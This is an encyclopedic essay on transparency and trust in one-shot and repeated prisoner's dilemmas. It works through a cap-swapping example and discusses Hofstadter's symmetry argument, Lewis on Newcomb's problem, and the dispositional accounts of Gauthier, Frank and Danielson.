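# Transparency and trust in one-shot and repeated prisoner's dilemmas

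## The prisoner's dilemma and what players can know about each other

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players in which each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied puzzles of this form in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the name and the story to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the story, the police hold two accomplices in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers both the same terms. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by confessing. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole.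 If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge.

The same structure occurs in ordinary trade. Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and each would rather have two caps than one. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap without knowing what the other has decided. This example, also from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suits this subject better than the prisoners do because it is easy to ask what Rose would have to know about Bill before it made sense to give him her cap.

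### Why each player does better by defecting

Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects alone. Each player gets R, the reward, when both cooperate, and P, the punishment, when both defect. S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. With the values 3, 2, 1 and 0, and with Rose's payoff first in each cell, it looks like this:

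| | Bill cooperates (gives his cap) | Bill defects (keeps his cap) |
|---|---|---|
| Rose cooperates (gives her cap) | R, R = 2, 2 | S, T = 0, 3 |
| Rose defects (keeps her cap) | T, S = 3, 0 | P, P = 1, 1 |

If Bill gives, Rose gets 2 by giving and 3 by keeping. If Bill keeps, she gets 0 by giving and 1 by keeping. Keeping earns her one more point either way, and Bill can reason the same way about her. So both keep, and each gets 1 when they could have had 2 if both had given.

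A strategy is a complete plan that gives a player's move in every situation where they might have to choose. When the whole game is one simultaneous choice, a strategy is just a move. Choices are simultaneous if neither player knows the other's choice when making their own, even if they choose at different times (*Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015). One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, as defection does here. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. Mutual cooperation is not one, because either player could raise their own payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

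In *The Incompleat Egoist*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1983) described the problem in terms of Pareto-optimality. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off. Every outcome in the table is Pareto-optimal except the equilibrium.

In the table above, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and gives the other player 2, whatever the other does. In *Translucent Players* (2016), the economist Valerio Capraro and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern describe the whole game in these terms. A cooperator gives up c so that the partner gains b, where b is larger than c. Setting b = 2 and c = 1 and adding one point to every payoff gives the table above.

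These payoffs stand for everything a player cares about, not just caps or money. Suppose Rose would feel so bad about cheating Bill when he cooperated that two caps were worth less to her than a fair swap. Then R would exceed T for her, and if Bill felt the same, they would be playing a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. So telling the players of a prisoner's dilemma to be kind does not help much, because the payoffs already include any kindness they feel.

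Rose needs to know only her own payoffs, not Bill's, to conclude that she should defect. Standard game theory assumes far more. It assumes common knowledge of rationality, which means that each player is rational, knows the other is, knows that the other knows it, and so on indefinitely. The argument for defection in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma does not need this assumption.

What the players know about each other starts to matter when only one of them has a dominant move. If Rose's payoffs stay the same but Bill values a fair swap at 3 and getting both caps at 2, he wants to give if she gives and keep if she keeps, so he has to predict her move. If he knows her payoffs and that she is rational, he can work out that she will keep her cap, so he keeps his. They get 1 each, whereas a swap would have given her 2 and him 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the dilemma classes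 this as a "common knowledge" version of the game. If Bill had known less about Rose, he might have given her his cap, so knowing more about a partner does not always help cooperation.

The game theorists Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger (1995) asked in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* how much players must know before their choices form an equilibrium. They found that players need to know less than many people, including the two of them, had supposed. If each player is rational, meaning that they maximise their own payoff given their beliefs, and knows their own payoffs and what the others will choose, the choices form a Nash equilibrium. Nobody needs to know what anybody else knows. When two players have only conjectures, or probabilities, about each other's moves, the conjectures form an equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, that the other is rational, and what the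 other's conjecture is. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, so Rose and Bill will both defect if they meet either set of conditions.

### One meeting, a known number of meetings, an open-ended series

Everything so far concerns a one-shot game, in which the players meet only once and neither can later reward or punish the other's move. In a repeated game, a player can make each move depend on what happened before, for example by giving today only if the other gave last time. The number of possible strategies grows very fast with the number of rounds. With two rounds, a strategy needs an opening move and a reply to each of the four possible outcomes of the first round, which makes 32 strategies. With three rounds, there are more than two million.

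Repeating the game tends not to resolve the dilemma if both players know how many rounds there will be. Rational players defect in the last round because there are no later rounds for their choice to affect. If both foresee this, cooperating in the round before cannot change what happens in the last, so they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. It requires each player to know a lot about the other, since at every step each must be confident of how the other will reason in later rounds.

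An indefinitely repeated game has no known last round. After each round, another follows with a fixed probability, the discount factor δ. We can also read δ as the weight a player puts on the next round compared with this one, and the mathematics is much the same. A payoff of x in every round is worth x + δx + δ²x + … = x/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, so steady cooperation at 2 per round is worth 20 and steady defection at 1 per round is worth 10. As δ falls towards zero, the game approaches a one-shot game. People sometimes use the chance of meeting again to explain why villagers are more courteous than city dwellers, or why customers tip better at the local restaurant than at one far from home.

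For repeated play, theorists usually also require R to be at least half of T + S. Otherwise the players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating throughout. The values 3, 2, 1 and 0 meet this condition, since 2 is more than 1.5.

### What one player can know about another

In a single meeting, knowing what Bill is going to do doesn't help Rose choose. If he gives his cap with probability p, whatever she does, she earns an average of 2p by giving hers and 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, by keeping it. Keeping it earns her exactly one point more for every value of p, so a better forecast never changes her choice.

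Even a player who is certain that the other has cooperated does better by defecting. David Hume described two neighbouring farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer whose corn ripens first wants help today, and his neighbour wants help in return tomorrow. If the neighbour helps, the first farmer will know tomorrow that his neighbour cooperated, but he will still do better by staying at home. The neighbour foresees this and does not help, so both lose their harvests.

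Knowledge about Bill can therefore make cooperation the better choice for Rose only if it reveals a link between their choices. His choice must depend on, or at least correlate with, what she does or what she is like.

Epistemic game theory, the study of what players know and believe, sorts the things a player may be unsure of under four headings. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on that field they are the structure of the game and its payoffs, the moves so far, what the others will do, and what the others are thinking. For the question of trust it is more useful to sort by what one can find out about the partner. Running roughly from least to most:

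1. The partner's payoffs. A buyer at a used-car lot knows that the dealer wants a high price, and may know nothing else about the dealer at all.
2. That the partner is rational. A chess player facing a stranger of good standing expects sensible moves and does not count on the gift of a queen.
3. The partner's past acts. Someone buying from a private seller on an auction site can look through the ratings that earlier buyers left.
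4. The partner's disposition, a standing rule that fixes how an agent will act toward each kind of partner. Most workplaces have somebody who will cover a shift for colleagues who do the same in return, and for nobody else.
5. The partner's full decision procedure, meaning the steps by which it gets from what it observes to what it does. People rarely know this about one another, but they know it about simple machines. A driver who has read the sign at a car park knows that the barrier lifts for a paid ticket and for nothing else.

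The order is only rough. Someone can know a seller's whole record without knowing whether the seller is rational, and past acts are often the best evidence of a disposition. For each item, it may also matter whether Bill knows what Rose knows about him.

The colleague with the shifts is a conditional cooperator, an agent that cooperates with partners it expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. Gauthier brought this disposition into the debate. It provides the kind of link Rose is looking for, because a conditional cooperator's move depends on what it expects her to do.

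Players' dispositions can leave the outcome open, which is why it helps to distinguish them from decision procedures, the steps by which each player settles on a move. Suppose two players are both disposed to do whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with these dispositions. An onlooker would need to know the players' decision procedures to predict which will happen, or whether the pair will reach a decision at all.

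Players can know each other's dispositions and procedures to different degrees. In the literature, a partner is transparent, or a glass box, if the other player can see the partner's disposition or procedure before acting. A partner is opaque, or a black box, if the other player can see only outward acts, and translucent if the other player can guess the partner's disposition better than by chance but not with certainty. Nobody thinks that humans are fully transparent. Firms and governments may be more transparent than individuals, since they often have to deliberate in public before they act.

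As Halpern (2013) points out in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, game theorists have traditionally assumed opacity, meaning that if one player switches strategy, the other player's strategy stays the same. Capraro and Halpern relax this assumption with α, the probability a player assigns to the partner detecting a switch from cooperation to defection. They have in mind signs such as the widened pupils that accompany deception, or poker players' "tells". When α = 0, the standard theory applies. α measures how visible a player believes himself to be, which may differ greatly from how well the partner can actually read him. Being readable matters as much as being able to read the partner, because Rose gains nothing from seeing that Bill is a conditional cooperator if Bill cannot tell what kind of player she is.

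### The question and four answers to it

Whether cooperation is reasonable for a player who cares only about its own payoffs depends on the setting and on what the player knows about its partner. The two may meet once, in a series with a known end, or in a series without one. The player may know its partner's payoffs, rationality, past acts, disposition or decision procedure. "Reasonable" can mean either that a single act of cooperation benefits the player or that being the sort of agent that cooperates does, and cooperation can be reasonable in one sense but not the other.

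Some writers hold that players can cooperate if each knows the other is rational, since two rational players in the same position will reason alike and therefore choose alike. Gauthier holds that cooperation is rational even in a one-shot game if the players can recognise each other's dispositions well enough. Many theorists of repeated games think a partner's inner workings don't matter if the discount factor δ is high enough, because each player can reward or punish the other's observed actions. Philosophers and computer scientists who model agents as programs argue that such agents can cooperate in a one-shot game by reading or running each other's code.

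## The view that knowing the partner is rational is enough

Most game theorists think that learning Bill is rational gives Rose no reason to change her move, because she does better by keeping her cap whatever he does. Learning that the other player is rational matters only to a player without a dominant move, like Bill in the version where he valued a fair swap most.

A minority think that knowing Bill is rational gives Rose a reason to cooperate, because he will reason as she does. The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport made a similar argument in the 1960s. The philosopher Lawrence Davis defended another version in 1977 and 1985. According to *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), he meant it to hold under certain conditions. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave the most vivid version in *Metamagical Themas* (1985).

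### The argument from symmetry

In the caps game, the argument goes like this:

1. Rose and Bill face the same problem, both reason perfectly, and each knows this about the other.
2. The problem has one rational answer, as a sum in arithmetic does.
3. Both will therefore reach that answer and make the same move.
4. This leaves two possible outcomes. Either both give and get 2 each, or both keep and get 1 each.
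5. Both prefer 2 to 1, so giving is the rational answer.

Hofstadter compares the players to a schoolgirl and a schoolboy in distant counties who both divide 507 by 13. Both get 39 without needing to communicate. If the girl first writes 49 and then corrects it, she changes her mind about what is in the boy's envelope, but she doesn't imagine that the figure inside has changed. Hofstadter thinks the same holds for a player who wants to defect because the others' moves are already sealed. If sound reasoning leads this player to defect, it has already led the others to defect too.

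The players might also randomise. If both give their caps with the same probability p, each expects 1 + p, so they do best by giving for certain. But if T were 6 and the other values stayed the same, two players using the same p would do best by cooperating with probability 2/3, for an average of about 2.33 each. Step 4 therefore holds only if R is at least half of T + S, a condition theorists usually add for repeated play.

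Hofstadter tried the problem on twenty friends in 1983. He asked each for a single move, which he would use against all nineteen others, and told them not to consult anyone. For each pairing, *Scientific American* would pay both players $3 if they both cooperated and $1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player would therefore get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter expected most of them to cooperate, but fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each.

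Hofstadter complained that the cooperators had cooperated for the wrong reasons. One did not want to go on record as a defector, and another had tossed a coin. A defector named Scott Buresh came closer to the symmetry argument than they did. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and so expected six or seven cooperators. He then worked out that defecting would pay about three times as much with that many cooperators, and defected. Hofstadter points out that this kind of calculation favours defection for any number of cooperators, because it treats the others' moves as independent of one's own.

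The result suggests that bright people seldom find the symmetry argument on their own, or act on it when they come close to finding it. But the experiment was hardly a fair test of what perfect reasoners would do, and Hofstadter later wished his letter had stressed how rational the players were.

Hofstadter also concedes that it is "not quite" enough for the others to be rational. They must also rely on one another's rationality, rely on one another to do so, and so on without end. He calls such players superrational. But this is very close to common knowledge of rationality, which the backward induction argument for defection assumes. The two camps can therefore agree on what the players know about each other and still disagree about what a rational player would do with that knowledge.

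Such a chain of reliance is also fragile. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a logician, invented a game in which twenty people sit alone, each in front of a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everybody gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Nobody can gain by exploiting the others, yet holding back has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that all nineteen others hold back is above one in ten. If they decide independently, each must be about 89 per cent likely to hold back. Wolf said he would push even if all the others were logicians. Hofstadter would not, but he saw how a slight doubt could grow once each player realised that the others might share it.

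### What will be the same and what Rose can change

The economist Ken Binmore, who defends the orthodox view, has written a long rebuttal of the symmetry argument. The objection to the argument is that Rose cannot change Bill's move just because it will match hers. An orthodox theorist can accept the first three steps and agree that two rational players in the same position will choose alike, since both will defect. But Rose cannot work out which move they will make from knowing only that they will match.

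In Hofstadter's own comparison, the schoolgirl can be sure that the boy will get the same answer as she does, but she can't make them both get 49 by preferring it. If defection is the right answer, then two rational players who cooperate have both made a mistake, even though they profit from it. Hofstadter says it is misleading to tell the players to take their pick, since they are supposed to work out the answer rather than choose it. Yet in the fifth step Rose does choose, by asking which of two worlds she would rather live in.

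The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez puts the complaint differently. He thinks the argument changes the game, as van Basshuysen (2017) reports in *Book review*. Once we rule out the two outcomes in which the players choose differently, Rose is choosing between payoffs of 2 and 1. That choice is easy, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

### Treating one's own choice as evidence

A more careful version of the argument considers all four outcomes. Suppose Rose thinks that Bill will match her move with probability r, whichever move she makes. If she gives, she gets 2 when he matches her and 0 when he doesn't, so she expects 2r. If she keeps, she gets 1 when he matches her and 3 when he doesn't, so she expects r + 3(1 − r), or 3 − 2r. Giving is therefore better when r is more than 3/4.

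With other payoffs, cooperation comes out ahead when

r > (T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)].

For Hofstadter's dollar payoffs the threshold is 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

Bill might be more likely to match Rose if she gives than if she keeps. In that case, she should give only if the average of the two matching probabilities exceeds 3/4. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure that he will give, whatever she does. He will then match her with probability 0.95 if she gives and 0.05 if she keeps. The average is 0.5, as it always is when his move is independent of hers, so she should keep. Rose may therefore be almost certain that they will do the same thing and still have no reason to cooperate.

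This calculation follows evidential decision theory, in which an agent weighs each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act. In causal decision theory, the agent instead weighs each outcome by how probable it would be if the act were performed, counting only what the act can cause. Rose's move can't influence Bill's, so a causal reasoner uses the same probability that Bill gives in both calculations.

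Evidential and causal decision theory disagree most sharply when Rose's partner is a replica, so like her that the two are bound to choose alike. If she starts out thinking her replica is equally likely to give or keep, she expects 2 from giving and 1 from keeping under evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, she expects 1 from giving and 2 from keeping.

### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers had already met this conflict in another puzzle, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box if he predicted that you would take it alone, and left it empty if he predicted that you would take both. Whatever he predicted, the two boxes together hold $1,000 more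 than the opaque box alone, but people who take only the opaque box tend to leave with a million.

David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. In his version, each prisoner may take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if the other leaves theirs. In both puzzles, I can take the thousand, and nothing I do now affects whether I get the million. The million depends on a prediction that I will decline the thousand in Newcomb's problem, and on my partner declining theirs in the dilemma.

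To close this gap, Lewis removes what he considers inessential from the prediction. It needn't come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as some process takes place whose outcome could serve as evidence of what a prisoner will do. The best such process is a simulation, in which a replica of the prisoner faces a replica of the prisoner's situation. An atom-for-atom copy would do, and so might a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, and for each prisoner that is the other prisoner.

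The partner can be a poor replica of oneself. With these payoffs, evidential decision theory favours declining the thousand if the average matching probability exceeds 0.5005. The threshold is that low because the million is worth a thousand times the sum the cooperator gives up. Rose's gift is worth only twice what she gives up, so she needs a matching probability of 75 per cent. Lewis concluded that the conflict between evidential and causal decision theory turns up in ordinary life, since prisoner's dilemmas are so common. But he accepts that the conflict disappears if the partner is too unlike oneself for the stakes, since both theories then recommend defection.

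Lewis would defect no matter how alike the partners were or how certain they were of deciding alike. He argues that whether his partner has defected is already beyond his control, and that either way he is $1,000 better off if he takes the money. He grants that people who decline it are justified in believing that they will probably get their millions, but denies that this gives them a reason to decline.

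Leslie (1991) thought that Lewis had not followed his own points to their conclusion. If an exact double of mine lives in another half of the universe and I want a bird killed there, I can throw a stone in the right way here, and my double must throw one too. Leslie says that I "quasi-cause" his throw, and holds that this guarantees results just as well as real causation. The example has some force for perfect doubles. But if Rose's partner matches her move 80 per cent of the time, her choice is only evidence about his and doesn't guarantee it, so the example leaves the dispute with Lewis unresolved in her case.

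In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed changing the theory instead. He treats the decision-maker as a computation that may run in more than one place or resemble computations running elsewhere. An agent that reasons this way takes one box and cooperates in the one-shot dilemma with another like it. According to van Basshuysen, the economist Giacomo Bonanno argues more modestly that a player's belief that the other will cooperate if she does can rationalise her cooperation. Neither proposal helps Rose find out whether Bill is such a partner.

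### Doubts about the link

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susan Hurley and Bermúdez have both argued that the dilemma and Newcomb's problem differ in important ways. As Badici (2023) reports in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, Bermúdez argues that a prisoner faces a Newcomb problem only if the players know they are similar enough to simulate each other, and that once they know this, they no longer face a genuine dilemma. Badici replies that Lewis never assumed so much confidence. The figure of 0.5005 supports this reply, because if that is the probability that the players match, they are almost as likely to differ, and so they still face a genuine dilemma. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also defends Lewis against Bermúdez.

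Bermúdez later added that Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma involve different kinds of choice. Someone facing Newcomb's boxes makes a parametric choice, in which she can treat her circumstances as given, while a prisoner makes a strategic choice, because the other prisoner is also trying to work out what to do. Badici answers that Newcomb's problem is enough like a game that two Newcomb problems can be combined into a strategic game.

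An earlier objection, from the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel, helps clarify what Rose has to know. Sobel imagined a player who is nearly certain of her own choice and, on separate grounds, nearly certain that her partner will choose the same. Suppose Rose has promised her sister that she will give her cap away, and Bill's friends have told her that he is tired of his. She can be confident that they will both give, but if she broke her promise, she would learn nothing about Bill. Badici accepts the example but denies that it hurts Lewis's argument, because a replica of Rose must reason as she does, not merely make the same choice.

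In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2022), Christoph Schmidt-Petri accepts Lewis's link between the two problems and draws on standard results about the dilemma. He argues that a player should take both boxes if the problem comes up once, and one box if it recurs an indefinite number of times. This may explain why one-boxing appeals to so many people, who are used to dealing with the same partners repeatedly. It doesn't refute the evidential argument, which doesn't rely on later rounds. Someone who already accepts causal reasoning in the one-shot case will agree with Schmidt-Petri, but a one-boxer will want to know why playing only once should change what she can infer from her choice.

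### Correlation and reciprocity

So far Bill's move has been linked to Rose's because the two think alike, which we can call correlation. Their moves can also be linked by reciprocity. Bill might think nothing like Rose but be good at predicting her, just as a moneylender can have a fair idea of which customers will repay without resembling them. If Bill is also a conditional cooperator, he cooperates when he expects Rose to. Her choice is then correlated with his belief about it, and his belief determines his move.

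We can measure both the similarity of Rose and Bill's thinking and his ability to predict her by how much more likely he is to give if she gives than if she keeps. In the caps game, evidential reasoning favours giving only when this difference exceeds one half. If their similar thinking accounts for 0.2 and his ability to predict her accounts for a separate 0.35, the total of 0.55 is enough, although neither would be enough alone.

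The two links require different knowledge. Correlation requires Rose to know how Bill thinks, but Bill need not have heard of her. Reciprocity requires Bill to know a good deal about Rose, and Rose to know both that he can predict her and that he will return the cooperation he expects. The link through reciprocity grows stronger as Bill learns more about Rose, but the link through correlation can weaken as Rose learns more about people like Bill. If she has watched a hundred of them play the game, her own choice adds very little to what she knows about the next one.

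Neither link seems strong between ordinary strangers, who have only a rough idea of how the other thinks and predict each other badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that twins are more likely than strangers to cooperate with each other, but there is no suggestion that they do so by reasoning about replicas. Reciprocity also gives most causal reasoners no reason to cooperate in a one-shot game, because Rose's choice cannot change a prediction Bill has already made. There might be an exception if Bill predicted her choice by running a simulation so detailed that she could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation, because her choice might then be what produced his prediction.

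### Being rational and reasoning alike

Lewis and Davis were both capable reasoners who thought hard about the same problem, but Lewis would defect against his own double, while Davis would cooperate with a partner enough like himself. If Rose knows only that Bill is rational in the everyday sense, that he thinks clearly and pursues his own ends, she doesn't know which of the two he resembles. If she instead defines rationality so that only Davis counts as rational, she has to find out whether Bill accepts Davis's argument, which is much harder than finding out whether he is rational in the everyday sense.

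Rationality isn't necessary for the link between the partners' choices either. Lewis remarks that partners may be alike because they are prone to the same sorts of irrationality. A shared quirk supports evidential reasoning as well as shared logic does, provided that Rose's choice is evidence about Bill's.

Suppose that among the rational people Rose might meet, a share s reason exactly as she does, and the rest always keep. If she gives, she expects 2s. If she keeps, the people who reason like her also keep, so she gets 1. Giving therefore has the higher expected payoff only if more than half of them reason as she does. A program can sometimes check whether its partner's code is a copy of its own, but Rose has to estimate s from what she knows of people.

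Hofstadter's friends were further from that point than the six cooperators might suggest. Each of the fourteen defectors earned $43. If one of them had cooperated instead, and k of the other thirteen had reasoned the same way and switched too, that player would have earned 3(6 + k) dollars, assuming the original six cooperated in any case. This exceeds $43 only if k is at least nine. Hofstadter had chosen the players himself and thought them all very bright, but he still could not tell how they would reason. He had guessed that Dorothy Denning would cooperate and that her husband Peter would defect, and each did the opposite.

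## The view that a visible disposition makes one-shot cooperation rational

Gauthier thinks players can cooperate in a single meeting because each can see what sort of player the other is. Hofstadter hoped instead that they would cooperate because they reason alike.

*Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) describes how Gauthier takes his problem from an argument in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes argues there with a character he calls the Foole, who doubts that it is always reasonable to keep an agreement. The Foole can admit that making the agreement was a good idea, but he wants to know why he should keep it when breaking it would benefit him more.

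### Two dispositions

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) compares two kinds of player. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever brings him the highest payoff. A constrained maximizer passes up that payoff to do her part in a fair arrangement that benefits everyone, if she expects the others to do theirs. She is the conditional cooperator described earlier, except that she also requires the arrangement to be fair.

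Sugden explains in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that she will do her part if the result is close enough to what rational bargainers would have agreed to and the others are likely enough to join in. In the caps game, the fair arrangement is the swap.

A straightforward maximizer may also cooperate for years with someone he expects to meet again. The two kinds of player act differently when they expect no further rounds, as in a one-shot game or the last round of a series.

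Suppose first that everyone is transparent. If Rose is a constrained maximizer and meets another, each sees the other's disposition, they swap caps, and both get 2. If she meets a straightforward maximizer, she sees that too, keeps her cap and gets 1. If Rose is a straightforward maximizer, she gets 1 whoever she meets. She would get 3 if a constrained maximizer gave her a cap, but none will, because they can see her disposition. If a share r of the people she might meet are constrained maximizers, she averages 1 + r as a constrained maximizer and 1 as a straightforward one. The constrained disposition therefore gives her a higher average payoff even if only one person in a hundred shares it.

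Keeping her cap would still earn Rose one more point. But if she were the sort of player who would keep her cap, Bill would have seen that and kept his too.

### When players can only half see each other

People misread one another, so Gauthier also considers translucent players. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for another constrained maximizer with probability q, and he exploits her by defecting while she cooperates. Otherwise, both defect.

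Start every player at P, the payoff from mutual defection. A constrained maximizer gains R − P whenever she and another recognise each other, which happens in a share rp of her meetings. She loses P − S whenever a straightforward maximizer takes her in, which happens in a share (1 − r)q. He gains T − P whenever he takes in one of her kind, which happens in a share rq of his own meetings. So they expect:

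- Constrained maximizer: P + rp(R − P) − (1 − r)q(P − S)
- Straightforward maximizer: P + rq(T − P)

Requiring the first to exceed the second, and dividing through by rq(R − P), gives the condition under which the constrained disposition pays:

p/q > (T − P)/(R − P) + [(1 − r)/r] × (P − S)/(R − P)

The first term on the right compares what a cheat gains with what two honest players gain. The second reflects the constrained maximizer's losses to cheats, and it grows as constrained maximizers get rarer. In the caps game the right-hand side is 2 + (1 − r)/r. The table gives some values, along with the payoffs when p is 0.6 and q is 0.1, so that p/q is 6.

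| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | p/q must exceed | Constrained maximizer expects | Straightforward maximizer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 2.33 | 1.43 | 1.15 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| 1/5 | 6 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 1/10 | 11 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

The condition in chapter VI of *Morals by Agreement* has the same form. Gauthier sets T at 1 and S at 0 and leaves the other two payoffs as variables. Dividing the caps payoffs by three gives 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which fits his scale and keeps every ratio the same.

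If constrained maximizers can't tell the two kinds apart at all, p/q is at most 1, and the disposition is never advantageous. In the caps game, a ratio of 2 or less is too low however many constrained maximizers there are. Above 2, the disposition is advantageous only if enough people already have it. With a ratio of 6, that means more than a fifth of the population. Gauthier accepts this, and says that being a constrained maximizer would not be advantageous in a world of Fooles. Sugden points out that Gauthier has no proof that real people meet these conditions, and that Gauthier relies on informal remarks about how well we read each other and how many decent people there are.

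The two probabilities also tend to move together. If Rose raises p by trusting people more readily, she will also trust more cheats. If she instead becomes so suspicious that p falls to 0.2 and q to 0.01, the ratio rises to 20, and her disposition is better for her than cheating even when only one person in ten shares it. But the advantage is small, about 1.011 against 1.002, because she now turns away most of the people she could have swapped with.

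Gauthier's model includes only two dispositions, though players might have others. It treats r as fixed and assumes that people meet at random. It also assumes that constrained maximizers either recognise each other or both defect, though in practice only one of them might trust the other. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) improves the argument by allowing for accidental exploitation.

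In the caps game, such accidents help Gauthier's case. Suppose each constrained maximizer recognises another with probability a, independently, and hands over her cap whenever she thinks she has met one. When two of them meet, each expects 1 + a points, since she gives up 1 point with probability a and receives 2 with the same probability. The condition becomes a/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r. With a at 0.8, q at 0.25 and r at one half, the ratio is 3.2, just above the required 3. Gauthier's version would count only the cases where both recognise each other, which happens with probability 0.64, so the ratio would be 2.56, below 3. It leaves out one-sided gifts, in which the giver loses 1 point and the other player gains 2.

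### Frank on emotions

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank suggested that emotions can make a disposition visible. He thinks that emotions such as guilt commit people to behaviour that is against their interest at the time, and that other people can often detect these emotions.

Suppose someone feels awful when she cheats, even if nobody will ever find out. If others can see this in her, they will choose her for ventures in which they couldn't catch a cheat, and turn away people who seem less troubled by conscience. Over a lifetime she may earn more than an opportunist. The signs have to be hard to fake, or opportunists would copy them. Frank's examples include blushing, tone of voice and the movement of facial muscles that most people can't control at will. He doesn't expect cheats to die out, partly because looking closely at people takes effort, and nobody will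 bother once nearly everyone is honest.

Frank's cooperators differ from Gauthier's in what they want when they act. Guilt can turn their game into the stag hunt described earlier. If guilt would take 1.5 points off Rose's payoff from cheating Bill, cheating him is worth 1.5 to her and swapping is worth 2. If he gives with probability x, she expects 2x from giving and 1 + 0.5x from keeping. She should therefore give if x is above two thirds, which makes a good forecast of Bill's move useful to her.

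Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, notes that a player can come close to being a constrained maximizer by changing her preferences so that she hates breaking the rules above all else. This makes it much easier to understand how somebody could go through with a cooperative act. But it doesn't help Gauthier with the Foole, who feels no guilt, so his payoffs really are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

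### Danielson's reciprocal cooperator

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson largely accepted Gauthier's approach but thought Gauthier had chosen the wrong disposition. A constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate, including people who would cooperate whatever she did. Danielson saw no self-interested reason to cooperate with these unconditional cooperators. His reciprocal cooperator cooperates only if its partner's cooperation depends on its own. It therefore cooperates with conditional cooperators but defects against defectors and unconditional cooperators.

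Here is what each type earns when everyone is transparent, assuming that conditional players who meet manage to settle on cooperation.

| | Meets one who always gives | Meets one who always keeps | Meets a constrained maximizer | Meets a reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Always keeps | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constrained maximizer | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

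The reciprocal cooperator never does worse than the constrained maximizer, and earns one point more from each person who always gives. If a tenth of the population always gives, its average advantage is 0.1 points per meeting. This is awkward for anyone who hoped to derive morality from self-interest, because the better strategy exploits the people who always give.

Reciprocal cooperation also requires more knowledge. A constrained maximizer needs to know whether Bill will give, while a reciprocal cooperator needs to know whether Bill would still give if the cooperator kept its own cap. Even a perfect forecast of what Bill will do can't settle that.

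Exploiting unconditional cooperators benefits other cooperators in one way, by removing the people defectors could exploit. In a population of constrained maximizers, unconditional cooperators earn 2 like everyone else, so they are under no pressure to change. If they become common, a defector can do well by exploiting them. Reciprocal cooperators exploit unconditional cooperators first, which lowers their payoff and puts pressure on them to change.

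Koons doubts that Danielson went far enough. He considers agreements that can divide the gains fairly or unfairly. Some people demand most of the gains. The "narrowly compliant" accept only fair deals, while the "broadly compliant" accept any deal that leaves them better off than no deal. Gauthier wanted everyone to be narrowly compliant, because refusing unfair deals discourages people from proposing them. But it is tempting to leave the refusing to others, since a person who accepts unfair deals benefits from the additional deals and is still protected by other people's refusals. In one of Koons's examples, the choice between narrow and broad compliance is itself a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

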